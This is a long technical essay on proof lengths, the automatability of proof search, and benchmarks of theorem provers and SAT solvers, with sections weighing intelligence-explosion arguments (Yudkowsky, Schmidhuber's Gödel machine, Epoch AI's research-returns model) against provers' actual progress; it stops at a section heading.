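Stronger axioms can shorten proofs by even more. Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of whole numbers, has a second-order extension that also covers sets of numbers, a third-order extension that covers sets of those sets, and so on. In his speed-up theorem, stated in 1936, Kurt Gödel claimed that moving up one level shortens some proofs by more than any computable bound. For any computable function f, some theorem provable at the lower level has a k-step proof at the higher level but no proof of f(k) or fewer steps at the lower. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) notes that Gödel never supplied a proof. Others proved versions that count symbols instead of steps, or that restrict the language, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave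 the first publicly known proof of the original claim.

An artificial example of this is the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence shorter than a googolplex of symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If a proof that short existed, Peano arithmetic could verify it by calculation and so refute the sentence, which would make the theory inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then the sentence has no such proof and is therefore true. Peano arithmetic can still prove it by checking every shorter string of symbols, but that proof is longer than a googolplex of symbols. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument in this paragraph becomes a short proof.

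The logician George Boolos found an example with no self-reference. It uses a function f for which f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2ʸ, and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos. The value of f(3, 5) already has almost 20,000 digits. The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has a certain property, given the rules for calculating f, that the number 1 has the property, and that if a number has it, so does the next.

An obvious proof counts up from 1, but it would need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Boolos showed that first-order proofs can't be substantially shorter without the cut rule, which lets a proof use an arbitrary lemma. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that this restriction applies to the methods automated provers rely on, including resolution. But Boolos gave a short proof in second-order logic. He called a property "inductive" if 1 has it and n + 1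 has it whenever n does, then showed that the values of f have every inductive property.

In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to modern provers for higher-order logic, which can define properties of properties. The provers failed without help. After Benzmüller and colleagues supplied definitions of "inductive" and "f(x, y) has every inductive property", several provers found short proofs without being given the necessary lemmas. When the two definitions were combined into one, the prover E found a proof in a few milliseconds.

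### Gwern's case against the complexity argument

Gwern attacks the argument from complexity more broadly, accepting its logic but considering each premise questionable or false. Gwern first writes out the steps that critics such as Naam leave implicit. The argument starts from the premise that most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve, including theorem proving, belong to hard complexity classes. Programs can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent can handle problems only slightly larger than its rivals can. Slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences even in the long run. The conclusion is that AI systems will change little, however many there are.

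Good examples support Gwern's reply that typical cases can be far easier than the worst. No known method efficiently finds the shortest route through a list of cities in every case, yet programs have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. SAT solvers have handled planning problems with 926,857 variables and 11.3 million conditions. The reply also applies well to provers, because the theorems people want to prove are not a sample of the worst cases.

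Gwern's point about approximation is harder to apply to theorem proving. By 2007, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 places within 0.05 per cent of the optimum, which is good enough for practical use. A proof can also be longer than necessary and still be useful, but it is not valid if even 0.05 per cent of its lines are wrong.

Gwern lists careful code and specialised chips among the constant factors that complexity classes leave out. He says these can make a program many times faster, and that a powerful agent can also obtain thousands or millions of times more computing power. How much this helps depends on the task. If a problem of size N takes N² steps, a thousandfold speed-up lets a program solve one 32 times larger. For a proof search with branching factor b = 5, even a millionfold speed-up adds only 8.6 steps to the length of proof it can reach. The defenders of a cap are therefore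 right that extra speed adds little to such a search as long as the method stays the same.

Small advantages can have large consequences. Gwern calculates that Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, would score 94 per cent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak but would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, if the shortest proof of an important conjecture has 21 steps, a prover that can reach 21 steps can settle it, but one limited to 20 cannot. How often this happens depends on which theorems people need, and complexity theory is of little help in predicting that.

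### Short proofs that are hard to find

A short proof helps only if someone can find it. Gödel raised this problem in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asking how long the best possible machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. He thought such slow growth was entirely possible.

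Such a machine would show that P = NP, which means that whenever a program can check a solution in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), some program can also find one in polynomial time. Most specialists doubt that P = NP. Buss argues against Gödel's hope from the premise that discovering mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together. People who expect methods to keep improving could fairly reply that this premise assumes much of what is in dispute.

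The modern version of Gödel's question is whether a proof system is *automatable*, meaning that some program always finds a proof in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest proof. Atserias and Müller proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. They took an arbitrary formula F and constructed a formula G stating that F has a resolution refutation of a given length.

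Suppose some combination of values makes F true. Then F has no refutation, so G is false. G also has a short refutation, because that combination makes every line of the supposed refutation of F true, but the last line would have to be a contradiction. If no combination makes F true, G has either an exponentially long refutation or none at all. (Atserias and Müller needed a slightly more complicated G to prove this.) A program that always found short refutations quickly could therefore test whether any combination makes F true by working on G for a limited time. One does exactly when the program finds a refutation in that time. Since this test is as hard as any problem in NP, no such program can exist unless P = NP.

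Ignoring constants, a G of size 10,000 has a refutation of little more than 10,000 lines in one of the two cases and needs about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, lines in the other. So even a prover allowed to produce very long proofs has no general guarantee of finding one in reasonable time.

Changing the proof system doesn't obviously help. A program can search tree-like resolution in only slightly more than polynomial time, but tree-like proofs may be exponentially longer. According to *Quantum Automating TC0-Frege Is LWE-Hard* (2024), most natural systems other than very weak ones appear not to be automatable under standard assumptions. Grover's algorithm could give a quantum computer a quadratic speed-up over brute-force search in any system. If each quantum step were as fast as an ordinary one, this would double the proof length within reach, by the formula for n, but the search would still take exponential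 time.

Nobody has yet proved that automating constant-depth Frege systems, a family stronger than resolution, is NP-hard for formulas in the standard form that SAT solvers use. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) shows that the construction of G can't settle the question in its basic form.

Extended resolution illustrates how a stronger proof system can be harder to search. The pigeonhole formula for 20 holes has 420 variables, so a proof can begin by introducing a new variable to abbreviate any of about 350,000 pairs of variables or their negations. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I*, a 2011 survey, reports that no class of problems is known to lack short proofs in extended resolution. It also reports that the system has no implementation, because "virtually nothing is known" about which new variables would shorten a proof.

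*Extended Resolution Clause Learning via Dual Implication Points* (2024) describes a SAT solver that automatically introduces new variables and consistently outperforms ordinary conflict-driven solving on three families of test problems. More than 10 per cent of the solver's decisions on those problems involved the new variables, compared with less than 1 per cent on 70 per cent of the remaining problems. Choosing a useful abbreviation is still the hard part, as it was for the provers that could find Boolos's lemmas but not his definition.

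### Progress without acceleration

The case for a cap is right that no program will find every short resolution proof quickly if P and NP differ, as most specialists expect. But the proof by Atserias and Müller relies on formulas built to encode the hardest SAT problems, so Gwern's distinction between worst and typical cases applies here too. Their theorem does not show how far a series of better methods could go on the theorems that people want to prove.

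The limit can keep moving without speeding up. To double the proof length within reach on a fixed budget, researchers have to reduce the effective branching factor, b, to its square root. Starting from 5, four successive doublings require b to fall to 2.24, 1.50, 1.22 and then 1.11. For a language model that guesses one step at a time, the chance of a useful step has to rise from 20 per cent to 45, 67, 82 and then 90 per cent.

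Self-acceleration would require these doublings to come sooner and sooner because provers were helping to produce them. Cook's way of removing a pigeon and Boolos's definition don't count as examples, since people devised both without a prover's help.

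## The view that a prover could speed up its own improvement

In 1965, Good predicted an intelligence explosion that would start with an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Even an excellent theorem prover doesn't meet this definition, so applying Good's conclusion to provers takes a further argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a machine needs much less than ultraintelligence to improve itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber instead turned the design of a better program into a theorem for the program to prove.

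### Returns on thinking

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as a question about investment, asking how much extra thinking a machine would gain by using some of its thinking to improve itself. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

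Yudkowsky calls the case of k below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". Performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested, so reinvesting the gains soon yields almost nothing. A machine that invests 1,000 units of work gets a return of ln 1,000, or 6.908. If it adds that to the original 1,000, the return rises to 6.915 and stays there, to three decimal places, in further rounds. But the return levels off only because every round starts again from 1,000. A machine that kept all its gains would go from 1,000 to 1,007 to 1,014 and keep growing indefinitely, though by less than 1 per cent a round.

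If k were slightly above 1, AI systems would behave like the world economy, which reinvests its output and grows roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky expects an explosion, which would happen if k were far above 1 and there were little delay between rounds. His main evidence is human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that better brains became exponentially harder to produce. He concedes that this is hard to quantify. It is also indirect evidence about proof search, where the exponential growth in computation follows from arithmetic for any fixed method.

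His other evidence is mixed, as he acknowledges. Adding hardware brings diminishing returns in chess, yet by his figures, the later program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. He concludes that no single law covers all returns on thinking, and that forecasters should model the causes of each curve instead of picking a favorite historical trend.

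His own model starts from what he calls recursion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the 2008 debate, he explains it as taking a record of progress under steady outside effort, y = F(t), and rewriting it as dy/dt = F(y). The machine's present ability then takes the place of time as the thing that drives progress. The result depends heavily on F:

| Progress under steady outside effort | Progress when the output drives it | Result |
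|---|---|---|
| y = ln t | dy/dt = ln y | slightly faster than linear |
| y = t | dy/dt = y | exponential |
| y = eᵗ | dy/dt = eʸ | infinite in a finite time |

The top row is Felten's equation for machines whose design resembles chess. Felten and Yudkowsky can therefore agree on how a feedback loop works but disagree completely about where it leads. A commenter on the post also objected that it was unclear which AI systems, if any, would make this substitution.

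Yudkowsky expects a self-improving machine either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow band of cases in between. He guesses that breaking through takes much more than an improved genetic algorithm (a program that evolves solutions by mutation and selection), but significantly less than a fast machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, with many copies working on computer science. The machine could be poor at most other things. He requires far less than Good did, but the one skill he still requires is design, which provers lack. Yudkowsky allows that below some level of this skill a machine may be no better at improving itself than a mouse would be at redesigning mice, in which case people have to keep making the improvements.

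### The Gödel machine

A prover would not need a separate skill at design if it could find better programs by proving theorems. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that works this way.

The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One works on an ordinary task, which could be anything from steering a robot to settling an open conjecture. The other searches for proofs. The machine also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own initial program, along with a utility function, a formula for how well it can expect to do over the rest of its life. With these it can prove theorems about itself. It improves in the following way:

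1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would change some or all of the existing code.
2. It looks for a proof that running this candidate now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds one, the machine runs the candidate at once. The change can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine left its code alone, it could find a better change later, so a proof in step 2 has to show that changing now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its utility function, so it can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

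In Schmidhuber's design, a better prover helps to produce a better prover, but each improvement requires a proof search. The machine tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. This helps because a short program can write a very long proof, whereas generating every proof in order of size takes exponential time.

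However, the search time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof technique. Suppose the programming language has 16 instructions and the machine needs a technique 20 instructions long. There are 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, programs of that length, and each gets roughly 1/10²⁴ of the running time. If the right one needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the machine will finish the proof after about 10²⁷ steps. At a billion steps a second, that takes nearly 40 billion years.

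Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal in the sense that, as problems get harder, its running time stays within a constant factor of the best technique's. In the example, that factor is 10²⁴.

He expects the machine to reduce such factors by rewriting its own proof searcher. It might easily prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of some subroutine is worth the moment the change takes. But doubling the speed of the whole search would extend its reach by only a quarter of an instruction (ln 2 / ln 16). Reusing earlier work could help much more. After each success, one version of the machine spends half its search time on techniques that build on the latest one that worked, just as a prover with a library of lemmas avoids deriving them again. The original searcher still has to achieve the first success.

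The machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof is too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, since people can't do much either if no proof exists. But people can keep a change because it works on test problems, as developers of provers usually do. A Gödel machine can record the outcome of an experiment as a theorem about what happened, but to act on it, the machine would need axioms that let it prove that past results make future success more likely.

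### Two loops that stopped

An optimizing compiler translates programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. It is itself a program, so it can translate itself. Suppose this takes ten minutes and the translated copy is twice as fast. If the copy then translates the same compiler, it finishes in five minutes, but it makes the same changes as before and produces an identical copy, so a third round also takes five minutes.

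*Sustained Strong Recursion* compares a compiler that optimizes its own code to an investor who buys a single bond. The compiler speeds up only once, because it then finds the same improvements faster but doesn't find any new ones. By contrast, an investor who reinvests 80 per cent of the interest on $100,000 of bonds at 5 per cent has a fund that grows by 4 per cent a year for as long as the reinvestment continues.

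A prover usually runs under a time limit, so speeding it up has a slight advantage: the faster copy can find slightly longer proofs. If self-improvement depends on proofs about the prover itself, as in a Gödel machine, it continues only if one of these slightly longer proofs establishes a further improvement.

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, had a more ambitious loop. It searched for promising ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply these rules to one another to produce new ones. It could even change the rules for making rules. In *Recursion Magic*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. A reader asked why, given that the program was by then a quarter of a century old.

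EURISKO did not keep improving itself, so the freedom to change every rule is not enough to sustain a loop of self-improvement. It is harder to draw a more precise lesson. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post proposing that volunteers rebuild the program, says its author knew of nobody who had confirmed Lenat's results or seriously tried to. The compiler is a more useful example because we know why it stops improving.

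### A model of the feedback loop

Neither example shows how strong a loop must be to keep going. Economists have a standard model of research that gives an answer, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Let A be the efficiency of a technology and E the research effort that goes into it. The growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = θA^(−β)E^λ,

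where θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort can achieve. The exponent λ measures how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is smaller, some of their work overlaps.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Their total effort is the amount of computing power, c, multiplied by the research they get out of each unit of it. If A measures that efficiency, then E = cA, and substituting this into the equation gives

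(dA/dt)/A = θc^λ A^(λ−β).

With c fixed, doubling A doubles the research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, so that r = λ/β exceeds 1. Economists use the same r for the returns to research.

For example, if λ is 1 and r is 0.8, then β is 1.25, and each doubling of A takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. If r is instead 1.2, then β is 0.83, and each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before.

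| Doublings of A | Total gain | Time if r = 0.8 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 times | 7.3 years | 5 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 24.6 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| 20 | about a million times | 164 years | 20 years | 8.3 years |

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity after 9.2 years. No real technology will do that, but the curve could describe part of the growth before that point.

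The system in the r = 0.8 column never accelerates, yet it becomes a thousand times more efficient within 25 years on fixed hardware. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that there is little between getting stuck and breaking through. Under Naam's rule, where r = 0.5, a machine can also improve forever without breaking through.

A loop with r below 1 speeds up progress even more if the hardware keeps improving. Suppose r is 0.8 and c grows at a steady rate. If people did the research and their effort grew at the same rate as c, A would eventually grow 0.8 times as fast as c. With the loop, A eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as c, which is four times as fast. The loop therefore makes progress five times faster, but it is not self-accelerating, because growth would fade if c stopped growing.

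Epoch AI cautions that the model treats thinking as the only input to research, when researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software may not greatly reduce that need. It also cautions that r = 1 is the exact threshold only if A measures how efficiently a program runs. A measure of how much data a system needs to learn, for example, doesn't fit the equation E = cA. Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

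### The time one round takes

In the equation, every improvement takes effect at once, but real improvement happens in rounds, because a person or program has to devise each change, build the new version and test it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, calls the length of one round the *generation time* and argues that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

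Yudkowsky's example of nuclear fission shows how much the generation time matters. The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran with k = 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,156 generations. The doubling took two minutes because a small fraction of neutrons appear only after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each generation would have been the same, but growth would have been more than a thousand times faster.

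Each round of improvement adds a finite amount, so a loop can reach infinity by a fixed date only if it completes infinitely many rounds before then. This is impossible if every round takes at least some minimum time. The rounds must get shorter, and fast enough that their total time is finite. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on take two years in total. If the rounds instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so the loop would never reach infinity, however much it gained in each round.

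If improvements in the r = 1.2 example arrive only every three months, the prover has improved about 37,000-fold by the time the smooth curve reaches infinity. It is still accelerating, because each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a rise to infinity in finite time, but not self-acceleration. If every round instead brought the same percentage gain, growth would speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, then settle into a steady exponential once they stopped getting shorter.

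*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says it is very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a new way to manufacture chips. Training a better model from scratch takes months. The fastest loops take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites its scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds a model its tasks and runs its commands. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes the system good at research, and the loop stops once the scaffold is about as good as it can be for that model. The compiler stopped improving for a similar reason, since it changed only its speed and not its method.

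The paper also cautions against reading too much into measurements of growth. Whether growth runs to infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of ability, so returns measured over a limited period cannot settle it. The measurements are also rough, and in the example the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 separates a slowdown from an explosion.

### How much of the research a prover does

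The most serious objection for provers is that the equation E = cA assumes the system does the research. Making a SAT solver twice as fast doesn't add a researcher to the team developing it, so E doesn't change.

Whether a technology does the research that improves it matters more than the size of r. In the example with r = 1.2, A went to infinity after 9.2 years. If a constant team of people did the research instead, the same technology would improve only 8.6-fold in that time, and its growth rate would keep falling.

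Many systems lie somewhere between these extremes and do a share s of the research. Suppose a project takes one year, and a prover does its share k times as fast as before. (This k is unrelated to the one from nuclear physics.) The rest still takes 1 − s years, and the prover's share now takes s/k. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

| Share of the research | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | Ceiling |
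|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10 |

If a prover does a tenth of the work, even an infinitely fast one can't speed up the project by more than 11 per cent. In the example with r = 1.2, that speedup would raise the gain over 9.2 years from 8.6-fold to about 9.5-fold.

Steve Newman, who writes Am I Stronger Yet?, makes a similar estimate for AI research in general. He thinks automating half the tasks is loosely equivalent to doubling the staff, and automating 90 per cent is like having ten times as many. These figures are the ceilings in the table, so they assume that the automated work takes no time. At 100 per cent the ceiling disappears, and the number of available chips becomes the limit. Experiments need the same chips that run the virtual workforce, so a large workforce could produce many ideas that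 it cannot test.

Newman gives chip design as an example of a feedback loop without runaway growth. Engineers design chips with demanding software that runs faster on better chips, yet the industry has not seen uncontrolled improvement. Running that software is only one part of the job, and Newman says manufacturing is the limiting factor. Like Naam's example of Intel, this is evidence against runaway growth but not against rapid progress.

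Even without such a bottleneck, a feedback loop can fail if each round uses more resources than it returns. Newman imagines a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on production and invests $5 million in research that makes the process 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to earn back its investment. The savings can pay for more research, which creates a feedback loop, but they are too small to finance rapid growth.

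Provers may also be good at parts of the work that don't limit their progress. The 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI systems improve fastest where a program can easily check the results, but that those parts of AI research weren't holding it back. Much of the rest was examining data, building intuition and making expensive bets. A reader who thought an intelligence explosion likely replied that future systems could beat people at all of AI research, including the untidy parts. That may be true of general systems, but not of a narrow prover, which works only on precisely stated problems.

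One weakness of the formula is that it holds the share s fixed. If proofs became much easier to produce, developers might use them for work they now do in other ways, such as proving a program correct instead of testing it. People whose tasks had been automated could also move to whatever work was causing delays. Both changes would speed up development by more than the table shows, but developers would have to make them, since a faster prover doesn't bring them about by itself.

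### Where the three views part

This model leaves the important quantities open, so people could accept it whether they expect a cap, expect better methods to keep raising the limit, or expect self-acceleration. They disagree largely about what those quantities are for real provers.

They disagree about how much extra compute helps. If each doubling of hardware adds only a small, fixed number of solved problems, a self-improvement loop that mainly makes a prover faster will stop producing gains almost as quickly as the compiler's did. If the gains are larger on the theorems people care about, speed alone will help the loop more than calculations about search suggest.

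A prover can also improve by training on its own proofs, which requires no skill at design. OpenAI's 2022 prover already did this. It would count as self-acceleration only if each round of training produced a larger percentage gain than the last, with no increase in computing power or in the supply of problems from people. If the gains shrink from round to round, the prover's ability will level off, though possibly far above where it began.

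Provers can speed up their own progress through research only if r is above 1 and they do nearly all the research themselves. The view that better methods will keep moving the limit doesn't depend on either condition, as long as people keep supplying new ideas.

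## What faster machines, more time and better algorithms bought classical provers

Classical provers and SAT solvers have a longer record than any other kind of prover. Developers have tested them on shared problem sets since the 1990s, and many of the old programs still run, so researchers can change the machine, the running time or the algorithm and see what each contributes.

### The Peter Principle Point

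Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner, who created the TPTP library, named the Peter Principle Point after the satirical rule, from a 1969 book, that employees get promoted until they reach a job they can't do.

To find a prover's Peter Principle Point, a tester runs it on a large set of problems and plots the solution times of the ones it solves, from fastest to slowest. The curve stays close to zero for most of its length, and the point is the bend where it turns sharply upward.

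Sutcliffe and colleagues fitted exponential curves to graphs of this kind for the provers of 1997 and 1999. The time needed for the x-th easiest problem is

t = ge^(hx),

where g and h are constants for a particular group of provers and problems. One group contained 314 problems. For each year, they combined all the available provers into one imaginary prover that solves every problem in the best time any of them achieved.

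According to the 1999 curve, the combined prover solves about 216 of the 314 problems in 300 seconds each. Another 300 seconds per problem adds about five solved problems, and 300 more adds just under three. Each doubling of the time adds ln 2 / h problems, here 4.7, whatever the starting time. The formula for proof length has the same shape, but this curve comes from the running times of real provers.

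The TPTP project relies on this pattern when it tests provers. It gives each one 300 seconds of processor time per problem and up to 128 gigabytes of memory. By 2023 it had collected more than a million such runs from 87 provers and variants, and about 40 per cent of the runs ended in a solution. TPTP's *Resource Limit Independence* recommends giving every prover enough resources to reach its Peter Principle Point and then judging it only by which problems it can solve. On this view, small differences between machines don't matter much.

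### Research and hardware in the late 1990s

The same curves can separate the effect of research from that of faster machines. On the 314 problems, the combined prover of June 1997 solved 181 and that of November 1999 solved 219. Sutcliffe and colleagues compared the times on problems that both could solve and estimated that hardware had become at most 2.23 times faster. The estimate is an upper limit because it attributes every speed-up to hardware, including any that came from better programs.

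With that much extra speed, the 1997 provers would have solved about 184 problems, so faster hardware accounts for only about three of the 38 additional solutions. The 1997 provers would have needed machines 449 times faster to solve 219 problems in the same time as the 1999 provers.

Sutcliffe and colleagues repeated the calculation for other kinds of first-order problem. The table calls a problem "Horn" if none of its statements offers a choice between two positive conclusions, as "Ann came by bus or by train" does. The last column follows from the fitted values of h.

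| Kind of problem | Solved in 1997 and 1999 | Hardware gain (at most) | Hardware gain needed | Problems per doubling of time, 1997 and 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No equations, Horn | 265 and 281 of 327 | 1.64 | 4.6 | 9.8 and 9.8 |
| No equations, not Horn | 105 and 113 of 131 | 1.07 | 31 | 1.7 and 2.7 |
| Some equations, Horn | 176 and 195 of 213 | 1.20 | 150 | 2.9 and 4.7 |
| Some equations, not Horn | 181 and 219 of 314 | 2.23 | 449 | 4.7 and 4.7 |
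| Only equations, in combinations | 69 and 93 of 112 | 3.81 | 3,424 | 2.6 and 1.8 |
| Only equations, each on its own | 309 and 334 of 358 | 1.59 | 13 | 7.5 and 4.0 |

Research contributed more than hardware in all six rows. A lower effective branching factor should make each doubling of hardware more valuable, but the number of problems gained per doubling (last column) rose in two rows, fell in two and stayed the same in two. In the row with 314 problems, better methods solved about 40 more problems at every level of hardware, but the gain per doubling did not change. Problem counts also depend on how many problems of each difficulty the library contains, so they are only a rough guide to how long a proof a prover can find.

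The larger figures in the "needed" column are extrapolated. The longest successful run of the 1997 provers on the 314 problems took 831 seconds, but the estimate of 449 depends on extending the curve to 228,101 seconds, or more than two and a half days.

Even well past the Peter Principle Point, a very large increase in time might still help. If the 1999 curve held that far, a thousandfold increase from 300 seconds to about three and a half days would add 46 solved problems, which is more than research had added in two and a half years.

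### Several short runs or one long one

Dividing a fixed amount of computing time among different methods can often work better than using it all on one. In *CASC*, Pelletier and Sutcliffe trace the idea to the prover Gandalf, which won the main division of the 1997 world championship. Gandalf tried one strategy for a short time and, if it found no proof, started again with another. Many of the stronger provers later adopted variants.

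Trying several strategies works because a search often fails for a reason specific to its strategy. A strategy that makes one bad choice early may spend all its remaining time on the consequences, while a different strategy may avoid that choice. Strategies also differ in their effective branching factor on a given problem, and the second strategy's is sometimes much lower.

In *Sledgehammer*, Böhme and Nipkow (2010) measured the effect with three provers. Sledgehammer is a tool for Isabelle, a proof assistant similar in purpose to Lean. When a user has to prove an intermediate statement, or goal, Sledgehammer selects several hundred facts that may be relevant and sends them to outside provers. Metis, a slower prover whose proofs Isabelle accepts, then has to find the proof again using only the facts the successful prover used.

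Böhme and Nipkow took all 1,240 goals from seven existing collections of Isabelle proofs, on subjects ranging from the fundamental theorem of algebra to a security protocol. Nobody had picked the goals to suit the provers. The table gives the share for which each prover found a proof, followed by the share that Metis could then reconstruct.

| Prover | 5 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| E | 40% (37%) | 45% (41%) |
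| SPASS | 40% (37%) | 42% (38%) |
| Vampire | 35% (33%) | 49% (44%) |
| All three in parallel | 48% (44%) | 54% (48%) |

Böhme and Nipkow found that three provers running in parallel for 5 seconds gave the user as many usable proofs as the best single prover running for 120 seconds, using an eighth of the processor time and a twenty-fourth of the waiting time. This result led the Isabelle developers to make Sledgehammer run provers in parallel by default.

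Vampire gained 14 percentage points from the longer run, while SPASS gained only two. Böhme and Nipkow attribute the difference to Vampire running several strategies in sequence, which neither of the other two provers did at the time. How much a prover gains from extra time therefore depends partly on whether it has new strategies to try.

They found that the average success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time limit. Vampire's 14-point gain over this range comes to about three points per doubling. But when they doubled the limit again, to 240 seconds, Vampire found only ten more proofs, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. E found nine more and SPASS none.

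Part of this flattening probably comes from the test rather than the search. Of the 1,240 goals, 72 need induction, which these provers could not do on their own, and some others became unprovable because Sledgehammer left out a necessary fact. No amount of time would help with those. The experiment shows that users who wanted a quick answer gained much more from running a second and third prover than from waiting longer.

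### Old SAT solvers on new machines

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares hardware and algorithms more directly, by running old and new SAT solvers on both an old and a new computer. The old computer had a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor from 1999. The new one, from 2019, had an Intel Xeon that ran at up to 3 gigahertz. Every solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

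| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 118 |

The three newer solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old machine, and the three older ones solved an average of 80 on the new machine. By this measure, two decades of work on algorithms helped slightly more than two decades of hardware improvements. Each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem solved by at least one of its three solvers. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

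The last column is more informative about diminishing returns. The same change of machine gave the older solvers an average of 27 more problems and the newer ones, with their better methods, 97, more than three times as many. The total improvement therefore can't be divided neatly into a share for hardware and a share for software. If the hardware is replaced first, it adds 27 problems and the new software then adds 111. In the opposite order, the software adds 41 and the hardware 97.

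Differences in programming could explain some of this, since people with different skills wrote the six solvers. Fichte and colleagues also tested three solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote them in a uniform style to illustrate methods from different periods. The simplest, which simply backtracks when it reaches a conflict, solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one. The solver that looks ahead before each choice went from 15 to 20, and the one that learns from conflicts went from 31 to 98. When a separate program simplified the problems first, the backtracking solver solved 45 instead of 4, so better methods can help without improving the search itself.

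These results fit the theory that conflict-driven learning is exponentially stronger than simple backtracking, because a solver that keeps repeating the same failed searches wastes much of a faster processor's extra speed.

The choice of problems may have exaggerated the advantage of the newer solvers. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older set because it was too easy for modern programs. They settled on a set of 200 problems, drawn largely from competitions in 2009 and 2012, after Glucose had solved 189 of them on modern hardware. Much of the set was therefore too hard for the new solvers on the old machine but solvable on a modern one. A faster machine makes the most visible difference on such problems, and would have given every solver almost no gain on very easy or very hard ones.

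Siege is also an exception to the pattern: it dates from 2003 but still gained 56 problems. MapleSat19, which had won a solver competition in 2019, did worse on the old machine than either of the other new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. If so, part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from fitting them to the hardware of their time.

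### Slower progress in the TPTP library

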